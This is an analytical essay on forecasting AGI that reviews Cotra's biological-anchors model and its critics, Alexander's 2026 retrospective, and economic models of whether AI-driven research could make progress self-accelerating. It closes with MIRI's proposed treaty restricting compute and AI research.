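Bostrom's doubt about backpropagation was partly right. Hoffmann's results imply about 20 training tokens for every parameter. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND FLOP, so compute grows as 120N², and a network ten times as large needs a hundred times as much. Training costs do rise steeply with size, as he wrote, but developers can afford quadratic growth. He also objected that somebody has to supply the right answer for every output. Language models avoid this because the right answer is the next token in the text.

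He had guessed that the brain might use only two or three learning rules, and one rule has taken artificial networks remarkably far. He had also guessed that scientists would know the brain's rules by 2012, which happened to be the year of AlexNet. But he expected the rules to come from neuroscience, and AlexNet used the old rule he had set aside.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that more computing power would let people build AI with less understanding of it. This describes deep learning well, since developers can predict a model's loss before they train it but still test it to find out what it can do. His expectations about design have been less accurate. He thought general-purpose methods such as neural networks would help in the early stages of building a mind but could not replace a detailed design of its parts. Kaplan's group found that the arrangement of a network's layers made almost no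 difference, and the developers who gained most used a fairly simple design and made it larger.

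## The dispute over forecasting AGI from biological compute estimates

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but not to train one. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy rebuilt the hardware argument around training. She presented the result, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), as unfinished work that did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

Cotra forecast "transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defined this in his summary of her report, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". An AI that could do most human intellectual work would qualify, and both sides of the dispute mostly argued as though she was forecasting AGI.

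In the inequality C ≥ R(K), Moravec and Bostrom had used an estimate of the brain's computation per second for R. Cotra used training compute for both C and R. She also made R fall over time, so her forecast included a figure for the growth of knowledge.

### How the forecast works

A biological anchor is a quantity taken from brains or evolution and used to estimate the compute AGI requires. Cotra used six, three of which are versions of the same calculation:

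| Anchor | What training has to match | FLOP with 2020 methods (median) | Years to halve | FLOP by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes while a person grows up | 10^28 | 3.5 | 10^26 |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learning from examples that last seconds | 10^31 | 3 | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | A network as fast as a brain, with one parameter for each byte of the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 | 3 × 10^30 |
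| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with examples that last hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 2 | 3 × 10^31 |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same again, with examples that last up to years | 10^38 | 2 | 10^34 |
| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems computed before humans appeared | 10^41 | 2 | 10^36 |

At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP a second, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times higher, which allows for artificial networks learning much less efficiently than children do.

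The neural-network anchors start from a network that runs at about 10^16 FLOP a second and needs about 10^13 training examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10^29 FLOP. But a network learning to carry out long projects may get no feedback for hours or months, and it has to run all that time to learn from one example. An example that lasts a day takes 86,400 times as much computation as one that lasts a second. Nobody knew how long the examples had to be, and the medians for the three example lengths, or horizons, differ by a factor of ten million.

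The genome anchor resembles Moravec's point that the genome is far too small to specify an adult brain. The anchor assumes that training works much as evolution did, on a small set of parameters. For the evolution anchor, Cotra counted only nematode worms, because they are so numerous that including other animals would barely change the total.

Epoch AI reports that she gave the six anchors a combined 90% of the weight and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. She put 65% on the neural-network anchors, including 30% on the medium horizon, the largest share.

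She compared these requirements with the amount of compute that somebody could afford. GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, had used about 10^23 FLOP. She expected hardware prices to keep falling and spending on training to grow quickly until the size of the economy limited it.

The last input was algorithmic progress. Cotra's main evidence was that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards AGI, with a halving every two to three years for most anchors. AlexNet's task was narrow and had a clear score, so researchers could work directly on improving that score, but nobody could measure progress towards an AI that did not exist. AGI might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Scott Alexander quotes the passage in his February 2026 review,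 *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

Alexander's earlier summary, *Biological Anchors* (2022), gives Cotra's result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that these dates were roughly her own view, all things considered, when she published them.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky accepted the trend in computing power but rejected the figures Cotra compared it with. He argued that the amount of compute AGI needs depends on what its builders know, and that nobody can find that amount by studying brains.

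He illustrated the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if this were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end, because nobody knows what the minimum is now. Guessing the minimum in several ways and averaging the guesses would not help. He thought Cotra had done much the same with her anchors.

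Yudkowsky also compared computation with energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought an AI would differ from a brain as much in how it uses operations as in how it uses energy. He thought comparing brains and AIs by operations seems more reasonable only because people know less about how brains and future AIs use them.

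Karnofsky answered this well by saying he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, and if it had reached roughly an insect's abilities at roughly an insect's power consumption. He thought computation did have properties like these. Scaling laws support him on steady improvement, at least for a given method.

Yudkowsky's stronger argument is that new methods change how AI uses compute in ways nobody can foresee. When Moravec wrote, programmers typically wrote a chess program and ran it without a huge training phase first. As late as 2007, the leading entry in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings for Netflix combined 107 separate models. Yudkowsky explained that its makers had no standard way to get better results by putting far more compute into one model. He expected at least one more change of this size by 2050. If that happens,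 AGI might not have anything like the parameters and training examples that Cotra counted.

Cotra's model assumed that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years, and Yudkowsky tested this assumption against past progress. That rate implies that methods became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, researchers using 2006 techniques could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. Researchers could also have matched GPT-2 with about twice its compute, without using transformers or anything else invented after 2017. Yudkowsky found both implausible. Later estimates of how much compute the transformer saved at large scale, including the 352-fold figure from Gundlach and colleagues, suggest that he was right to object.

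Two of his other remarks have held up less well. He suggested that a small change such as mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of a network works on each token, might upset Cotra's numbers, though he doubted that this particular design would go anywhere. Developers have since used it in very large models, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it reduces the compute needed by about a factor of two, and Cotra had already allowed for that much improvement every two or three years. He also suspected that the exact GPT design, trained with the techniques of 2021, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Later models went well past GPT-4. This doesn't strictly refute him, because their developers had also changed the training methods, but deep learning as a whole has not stopped at the limit he expected.

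Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the date itself. He argued that forecasters tend to put AGI about 30 years away whenever they write, an observation he credits to the writer Charles Platt, and Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts did not fit the pattern very closely and that people had drawn quite different dates from Cotra's report. His own median was 40 years away, and some people he knew had arrived at 15 or less. He added that "a few decades" had probably been a good answer for the last few decades. For example, someone who predicted in 2000 that AGI was 30 years away will have been right if it arrives in 2030.

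Yudkowsky declined to name a year, but he admitted that he behaved like someone whose median estimate for AGI was well before 2050. He thought deep learning would remain the leading method until AGI only if AGI came soon, because with more time researchers would find a method that needed less compute. He also thought people should not expect more than about two years' warning.

### What Moravec had predicted

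Yudkowsky used Moravec as his main example of a forecast that got the hardware right and the AI wrong. In the dialogue, an imaginary Moravec who has just published *Mind Children* (1988) expects supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations a second by about 2010. He has estimated from the retina that the brain runs at this speed, so he expects strong AI at about the same time. Yudkowsky gives 2008 as the year the hardware arrived, but the fastest machine of 2000 already ran at about that speed.

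Several commenters objected to the date for AI attributed to Moravec. Paul Christiano called the charge uncharitable and thought it probably came from a misreading. He traced it to a sentence about computing power rather than AI, in which Moravec wrote that, if the trend continued, $10 million supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations a second before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers would do so by 2030. Christiano thought the surrounding text put the major effects of AI between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars.

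Other commenters found passages about AI itself in the same book. One contains the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", or 2028. In another, Moravec expects machines to surpass humans in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that Moravec's later forecast also predicted only when cheap hardware would arrive, which Moravec thought was necessary for serious research to begin.

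Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have revised his argument between 1988 and 1998, after seeing ten more years pass. That cannot explain the phrase about 40 years, which is in the 1988 book. On this evidence, Yudkowsky's charge doesn't hold for 1988. The year 2028 is still ahead and within the range that many forecasters now give. Moravec's ten-year forecast of 1976 failed, but the hardware was late too, so it isn't an example of an accurate hardware forecast leading to a wrong date for AI.

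The AI alignment researcher Adam Shimi thought this dispute missed the point, because Yudkowsky's complaint was that Moravec's method was unsound, whatever date it produced. A bad method can give a good date by luck, but Yudkowsky also presented Moravec's failure as evidence that such forecasts don't work. Without that failure, Yudkowsky has to rely much more on his argument about unknown knowledge.

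### Shulman's case for modelling compute

Carl Shulman defended the attention Cotra gave to compute. He argued that compute had grown far more than research labour, and that it also helps indirectly, because researchers with more compute can run more experiments and methods that need large machines become worth developing. He therefore thought compute deserved most of the modelling effort, though forecasters should also consider labour and time.

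He then set out what a forecaster can learn from it:

- The compute used by evolution makes extremely high estimates of what AGI needs unlikely, since human engineers have advantages that evolution lacked.
- A network smaller than an insect's brain is less likely to produce AGI than one of middling size.
- Spending on training was rising so fast that the next decade or so would cover a substantial share of the remaining orders of magnitude. That decade therefore deserved a large share of the probability.
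- If hardware progress later slows and spending levels off, the chance of AGI in any one year will fall.

A forecaster can use these considerations to judge which decades deserve more probability, but not to produce a particular date. Yudkowsky's joke about IQ doesn't answer this argument, because evolution gives at least a rough idea of how much compute would be more than enough. Shulman thought Yudkowsky had confused the claim that hardware is not the only thing that matters with the claim that it is not the most important.

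Vanessa Kosoy, who had pointed out that steady labour still produces new algorithms, pressed him by asking whether Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 on any amount of compute, or whether the search methods of old chess programs could match AlphaGo. Mark Xu, another commenter, replied that every method has a range of compute in which it works well. Within an old method's range, a new method may not be much better, and its main benefit is that it continues to improve where the old one levels off. On this view, most of the improvement comes from compute, although people could not have used that compute without the new method.

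Kosoy found this interesting but asked why performance should rise smoothly with compute when researchers switch between very different methods. She also did not see why anyone should trust the neural-network anchors. If the methods of 2020 levelled off before they reached AGI, researchers would turn to others, whose compute requirements might grow in a completely different way. Xu answered that the efficiency of methods had improved fairly predictably, so a forecaster could extend that trend without knowing what the next method would be. He admitted that the hard part was estimating how much compute AGI would require with the methods of 2020.

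### A bound or a best guess

Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had attacked an assumption Cotra did not make, that deep learning would produce AGI. In his reading, she had estimated when people could afford to build AGI by one very expensive route, and argued that somebody would probably have built it by then, by that route or a cheaper one. New methods could therefore bring the date forward but could hardly push it back, so he treated the forecast as a soft upper bound.

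Yudkowsky had anticipated this in his dialogue. He answered that the calculation gives an upper bound only if the compute-heavy route would work at all, and he thought it probably would not. His imaginary opponent objected that if the route fails, Cotra's dates might be too early, so Yudkowsky could not also claim to know that they were too late. Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice" in this. He wrote that we can learn very little from the biological estimate, and that he thought the dates were too late for separate reasons.

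Karnofsky thought the expensive route would probably work given enough compute and decades of improvements, if not with the exact GPT design then with something similar. He also doubted that anyone should confidently expect a new paradigm by 2040, since deep learning had been the main source of breakthroughs for nearly a decade.

Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to evolution. Shimi had argued that evolution and human researchers search so differently that knowing how much compute one needs tells us little about how much the other needs. Karnofsky replied that even when two processes are very different, it can still be reasonable to guess that the more intelligent one needs no more compute than the other. He noted that even the evolution anchor implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century.

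However, the evolution anchor may not be a true upper bound. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that animals evolved in a whole world, and that anyone repeating the process on computers would have to simulate one. Cotra's total covers the animals' nervous systems. Storing text or running a video game for an AI to learn from takes few computing resources, but simulating an environment rich enough for intelligence to evolve could take a great many.

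Karnofsky's reading also fits only part of what Cotra wrote. She agreed that her method would tend to give dates that were too late, because it ignored cheaper routes. But she thought other factors tended to make the dates too early, especially in the near term, when developers might have enough compute but lack suitable data or have to wait for safety testing and regulators. She concluded that her probabilities were best read as a rough central estimate. If AGI arrives in 2032, her forecast will have held as a bound but been about 20 years too late as a central estimate.

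### Alexander's review of 2026

By February 2026, Alexander could compare Cotra's inputs with more than five years of data, and he thought most of them had been remarkably accurate. AI had improved mainly because companies trained models on far more compute, as she expected. Her forecasts of hardware prices and spending were close, even though they implied giant data centres, which companies went on to build. Better methods had acted much like a multiplier on compute, and nothing had replaced deep learning.

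The anchors distorted Cotra's forecast less than critics had feared. Alexander thought the shortest and longest horizons were both wrong, because models had already moved beyond tasks that take a person seconds and he doubted that AGI would have to learn from examples lasting years. These errors roughly cancelled out, so using only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days would barely have changed Cotra's dates.

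Her growth rates were too low. Alexander took the comparison from John Crox, who in 2025 checked a later version of the model against data from Epoch AI. Effective compute here means a training run's compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods:

| Input | Growth a year in the forecast | Growth a year in the later data |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
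| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3 and does not appear in Alexander's text.) The compute estimate was wrong partly because it ignored that companies would allow longer training runs. The error in algorithmic progress was much larger. Cotra had expected methods to improve by about 30% a year, but later data put the figure at 200%.

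The effect on the date is easy to check. Alexander describes the distance from the models of 2020 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant growth rate g, covering it takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years:

- With both of the forecast's rates, it takes about 22 years.
- With only the growth in compute corrected, it takes about 18.
- With only algorithmic progress corrected, it takes about 13.
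- With both corrected, it takes about 12, which gives a date of around 2032.

Cotra's actual median was later than the first figure because she modeled growth as eventually slowing and gave some weight to much higher requirements. Tom Davidson had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043 in 2023 by allowing for AIs that speed up AI research. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. Alexander put the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra had moved to 2040 by 2022.

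Alexander traced the error in algorithmic progress to AlexNet. By 2020, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the large savings on that task, while efficiency improves faster at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that better methods gain more at larger scale. Cotra made the error worse by assuming slower progress than the AlexNet data showed. If she had kept the 16-month halving time, a 68% efficiency gain per year, the first calculation in the list would have given about 18 years instead of 22.

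The corrected rate is uncertain too. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.57-fold a year to tenfold or more. If compute also grows 3.6-fold a year, covering twelve orders of magnitude would take 16 years at the lowest estimate and less than eight at the tenfold rate. A forecaster can therefore get 2036 or 2028 from the same model, depending on which published estimate of algorithmic progress they use.

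Some critics had seen this weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two numbers. He was mainly thinking of Moore's law, but he also noticed how little research Cotra had done on algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought she was overconfident because she used single values for inputs that should have been ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI by what is now the median date.

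These results only partly support Shulman. On these figures, compute grew slightly faster than algorithmic efficiency, so it was still the input that changed most, and he was right to stress the decade after 2020. But Cotra predicted compute fairly well after studying it closely, and was badly wrong about the input she had studied least. The input that changes most may be one of the easier ones to predict, and forecasters do better to study inputs that are both important and uncertain.

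Yudkowsky was right that the dates were too late. Alexander credits his reasoning that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s. So far, deep learning has succeeded quickly. In about 2024, developers began to let models use much more compute while answering. Alexander saw this as the only notable change since the report, and thought it too small to be the new paradigm Yudkowsky had expected. So the dates were too late mainly because methods improved faster along the path Cotra had described.

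Yudkowsky had nevertheless identified the faulty input, which was the assumption that compute requirements halve every two to three years. His GPT-2 and Go examples tested that assumption, and it turned out to have caused most of the forecast's error. He took the absurd results as a reason to abandon the model, but someone who had used them to correct the halving time would have reached roughly the dates that many forecasters give now.

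Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, recalls doing something like this around the time Cotra published her spreadsheet. He says he changed each input to what he thought most likely and got a median of about 2030. A critic later asked him what use the method was if it could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, and suggested that he had started from his intuitions and then chosen inputs to match. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people often fit models to what they already believe.

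The critic's question also applies to Alexander's review. He could check the model's inputs against data, but he could judge its new date of 2030 only against other people's forecasts, many of which extrapolate from the same trends. The date can be properly tested only when AGI arrives or fails to arrive. If AGI arrives in about 2030, Crox's version of the model will have predicted it five years ahead, which is more warning than Yudkowsky thought anyone should expect. If AGI still hasn't arrived in the 2040s, Yudkowsky can fairly say that the corrected model failed for the reason he gave in 2021.

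## Whether research ideas can substitute for compute

Tom Davidson's revision of Cotra's model allowed for AIs that speed up AI research. How much they can speed it up depends on whether new ideas come mainly from thinking or from experiments on big machines, a question Moravec and McCarthy never settled. Once a company can run thousands of AI researchers, thinking is no longer scarce. These researchers might then make rapid progress with existing computers, or they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments on them.

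*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a commentary on the leading AI companies, predicts that within a year or two each company's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. Nearly all of these workers would be machines.

### Labour and experiments

Economists describe the trade-off with a formula in which labour and experiments can partly replace each other. Let L be research labour, human or machine, and let E be the compute available for experiments. If the two have equal weight, research output is

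F = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is near zero, output rises only if both inputs rise. When σ = 1, the formula becomes √(L × E). When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

If L, E and F all start at 1 and L rises to 1,000 while E stays at 1, the increase in F depends on σ. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and F is 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), or about 1.998, so a thousand times as many researchers only about double the output. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and F is (0.5 + 0.5 × 31.6)², or about 266.

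| σ | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution σ is below 1, extra labour can multiply output by at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). This ceiling is low when σ is 0.5 but very high when σ is just under 1. Someone can therefore believe that compute will eventually limit research and still expect a large speed-up first.

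Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give reasons to expect that compute will be a bottleneck and reasons to expect that it won't. More researchers could design experiments more carefully, choose better ones and learn from small runs what a large run would show. But ideas eventually need expensive tests, and OpenAI has found that many changes help small models but not large ones, which suggests that small tests can't always replace big ones.

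They then suppose that an AI can fully replace a human researcher and that the number of chips stays fixed. Better methods let the same chips run more copies, so labour grows in proportion to A, the efficiency of the methods:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a constant. If φ is above 1, each proportional improvement makes the next one easier to find; if φ is below 1, each makes the next one harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers getting in one another's way. When σ is above 1, F eventually grows in proportion to labour, and progress becomes explosive if φ + λ exceeds 1. When σ is below 1, F approaches its ceiling, and progress becomes explosive only if φ alone exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu think that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then have been enough to make progress explosive.

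People may also remain a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets experiment compute aside and models research as many tasks that must all be done, some of them only by humans. Running AIs more efficiently helps with the other tasks, but only more capable AIs can shrink the human share. A thousandfold rise in L is therefore not equivalent to having a thousand times as many copies of today's AIs.

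### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how companies had behaved as compute got cheaper. A company that wants the most research for its money will choose its inputs so that

ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

where w is the wage of a researcher and r is the price of compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to compute and the company responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2.

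They collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for years between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database, training compute from Epoch AI, and compute prices from the cost of renting processors. For wages, they used the companies' published accounts where available and job advertisements or salary websites otherwise. They report 27 observations, one per company per year, but the years they list add up to 25.

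As compute became cheaper, the companies bought far more of it per researcher, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that labour can replace compute fairly easily. But the leading models had also grown, so an experiment near their size cost much more in 2024 than in 2014. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which E is the number of such experiments a company could run instead of its raw compute. This gave σ = −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

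The second result is weaker than it looks because they had no data series for research compute. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They point out that this assumes the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which makes a close fit almost inevitable. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

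The first result is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated compute prices, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results of such checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, where their own theory makes an explosion implausible. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a laboratory would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

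### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ by estimating the strength of the whole feedback loop. Better methods produce more capable AIs, which do more research, which produces better methods. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. This happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

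- *The return to research.* This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be threefold a year, so the ratio is 1.
- *The response of capabilities to better methods.* They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Tripling the efficiency of methods adds about 7 points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 in their formula.
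- *The response of research to capabilities.* This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and they have almost no direct evidence for it.

The last number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

To test whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain an acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback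 is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be strengthening.

They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and it describes work on human tasks, which are only part of research. It also comes from a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview. These caveats make the conclusion safer. But 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the recent rate would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold.

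The threshold depends on how fast methods improve. If research effort still triples each year and efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. With the same growth in effort but Patel and Han's figure of 1.57-fold, the threshold rises to about 37%.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the missing number. They multiply the share of research spending that goes to running machine researchers by γ, which measures the value of better AIs relative to more copies of the same AIs. Estimates of γ from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. Nobody has published the actual share, but if γ is 0.3, companies would have to spend about half their research budgets on machine researchers to reach the threshold. If γ is 0.15, even the entire budget would fall just short.

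Even a loop that passes the test may not pass it for long. Suppose a training method has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Once AI has cut that part's compute to almost nothing, the whole process uses about half as much compute as before, and further work on that part saves almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where a program can easily check the result, such as by measuring how fast code runs, and less with the basic design of a model.

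METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, based an experiment on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, with each 1% gain taking roughly 16 hours of human work. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version of the program and up to $10,000 each. The models found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars, while human work kept producing gains for longer. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging fruit.

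This fits diminishing returns to labour, but one contest on a small model is thin evidence, and a more capable AI may find harder improvements. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists from Cunningham's group wrote that they did not find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities."

Gundlach's finding that better methods help most at large scale seems to favour the compute-centric view. If new methods help only in very large models, a million machine researchers with a fixed cluster will soon have nothing useful left to find. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected ever larger computers and had little reason to look for methods that work well on small ones. Machine researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have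 reason to look for them. The history of deep learning cannot show what they would find, because its researchers never had to work with fixed compute for long.

### What the companies report about themselves

Most of the available figures on automated research come from the companies that sell the AIs, and all of those below are self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues collected the first four, two of them from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The last is read off an OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced.

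| Company | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff's estimate of their productivity with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4-fold |
| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day | About 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | How often Claude made better research decisions than human researchers | 50% for models of 2025, 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
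| OpenAI | Share of research compute that runs coding AIs | 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily spending on coding agents | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August |

A share cannot exceed 100%, so OpenAI's coding AIs used at most 1% of its research compute at the start of those six months. The $600 a day would pay for four hours of a researcher's time at the $150 an hour METR assumed for its contest. Willison's best guess is that spending rose steeply in late July because staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

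Both of OpenAI's figures measure L, not F. They show that its researchers find the agents worth paying for, but not how much faster the research goes. Lines of code are a poor measure too, since an engineer with an AI can write more code than a problem needs. The comparison of research decisions is the most relevant, because choosing what to try next is how labour would save experiments. Winning 64% of such comparisons is a modest advantage, and Anthropic was judging its own product. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

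Forecasters read this evidence differently. In August 2025, METR asked for the chance that by 2029 effective compute would be growing three times as fast as before. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, since an AI could build its successor alone without speeding up progress much.

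### People who still expect a decisive insight

The formula for F assumes that research output rises smoothly with labour and compute. It leaves out the lumpy progress that Yudkowsky argued for in his debate with Hanson, in which one discovery changes what everybody's computers can do. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, still expects such a discovery. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes 2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack. He thinks their developers make up for its absence with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

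His main evidence is the human cortex. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and is simple enough for a small genome to describe. It learned to farm, do science and build rockets without any change of design. Nobody knows how it works, so there must be at least one powerful way of learning that researchers have not found. Bostrom also drew on the cortex's uniformity in 1998.

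Byrnes drew far more extreme conclusions about hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC could run a human-level AGI after researchers had spent a few years improving the algorithm. By 2025 he expected that one gaming processor could also train it, with a thousandth of the compute developers had used for language models in 2022. He thought that getting from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario that assumes present methods will continue to improve, allows millions of person-years.

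If he is right, the hardware overhang is already enormous. He expects that when the method arrives, the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AGIs. Progress could then be extremely sudden even if the AIs never improved themselves. He guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away.

A thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute is about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. A processor running at Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10^14 operations a second, would do that much computation in about 70 days, while a brain at that speed does more than a hundred times as much by the age of 32. So either the brain needs much less computation than Moravec thought, or the new method would have to learn far more efficiently than people do. Memory is another difficulty, because storing Bostrom's 5 × 10^14 synapses at a byte each would take 500 terabytes, about 20,000 times what the processor Byrnes named in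 2023 can hold. Byrnes can answer that a program need not copy the brain synapse by synapse, but then the brain no longer directly demonstrates that so small a machine is enough.

He also has to explain why nobody has found the method, given how valuable it would be. He replies that some good ideas come late, such as wheels on suitcases, and that mathematicians can take a century to find a short proof. These examples show that a simple method could have escaped everyone so far, but they give little reason to expect that somebody will find it within 25 years.

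In 2026 the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun still rejected large language models as a path to human-level intelligence, as Byrnes does. Someone can agree with them on this and still disagree with Byrnes about hardware, because a new kind of AI might need as much compute as the present one.

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance treat language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. The best evidence for their view is that the models keep getting better, including at research. Even if a better method exists, they can reply that language models doing research will find it as part of the progress already under way. Byrnes doubts this and thinks language models will help with the search only in the way other software has. He doesn't argue for his belief that they will never reach superintelligence, so a reader who doesn't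 already share it has little reason to be as confident as he is. But the case for present methods is an extrapolation, and a trend in test scores can't show whether there is a route that needs much less compute.

### Restricting computers and research together

Anyone who thinks a single idea could let AGI be built with little compute will find it hard to rely on controlling computers. In 2006 Yudkowsky dismissed such controls. By 2025 he supported them, but only together with controls on research. He and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. They offer the draft as an illustration, since neither is a policymaker.

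The proposal would restrict large clusters of computers. MIRI's *Summary* of a similar agreement explains that it limits training runs by the FLOP they use. *Article VIII* of the book's draft also restricts several kinds of research:

- better methods for creating the leading models, including any that make AI cheaper to develop or use;
- training methods that spread the work over many places or suit ordinary consumer hardware;
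- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- faster or more efficient AI chips, and better ways of making them.

An international body would classify each activity as either controlled or banned.

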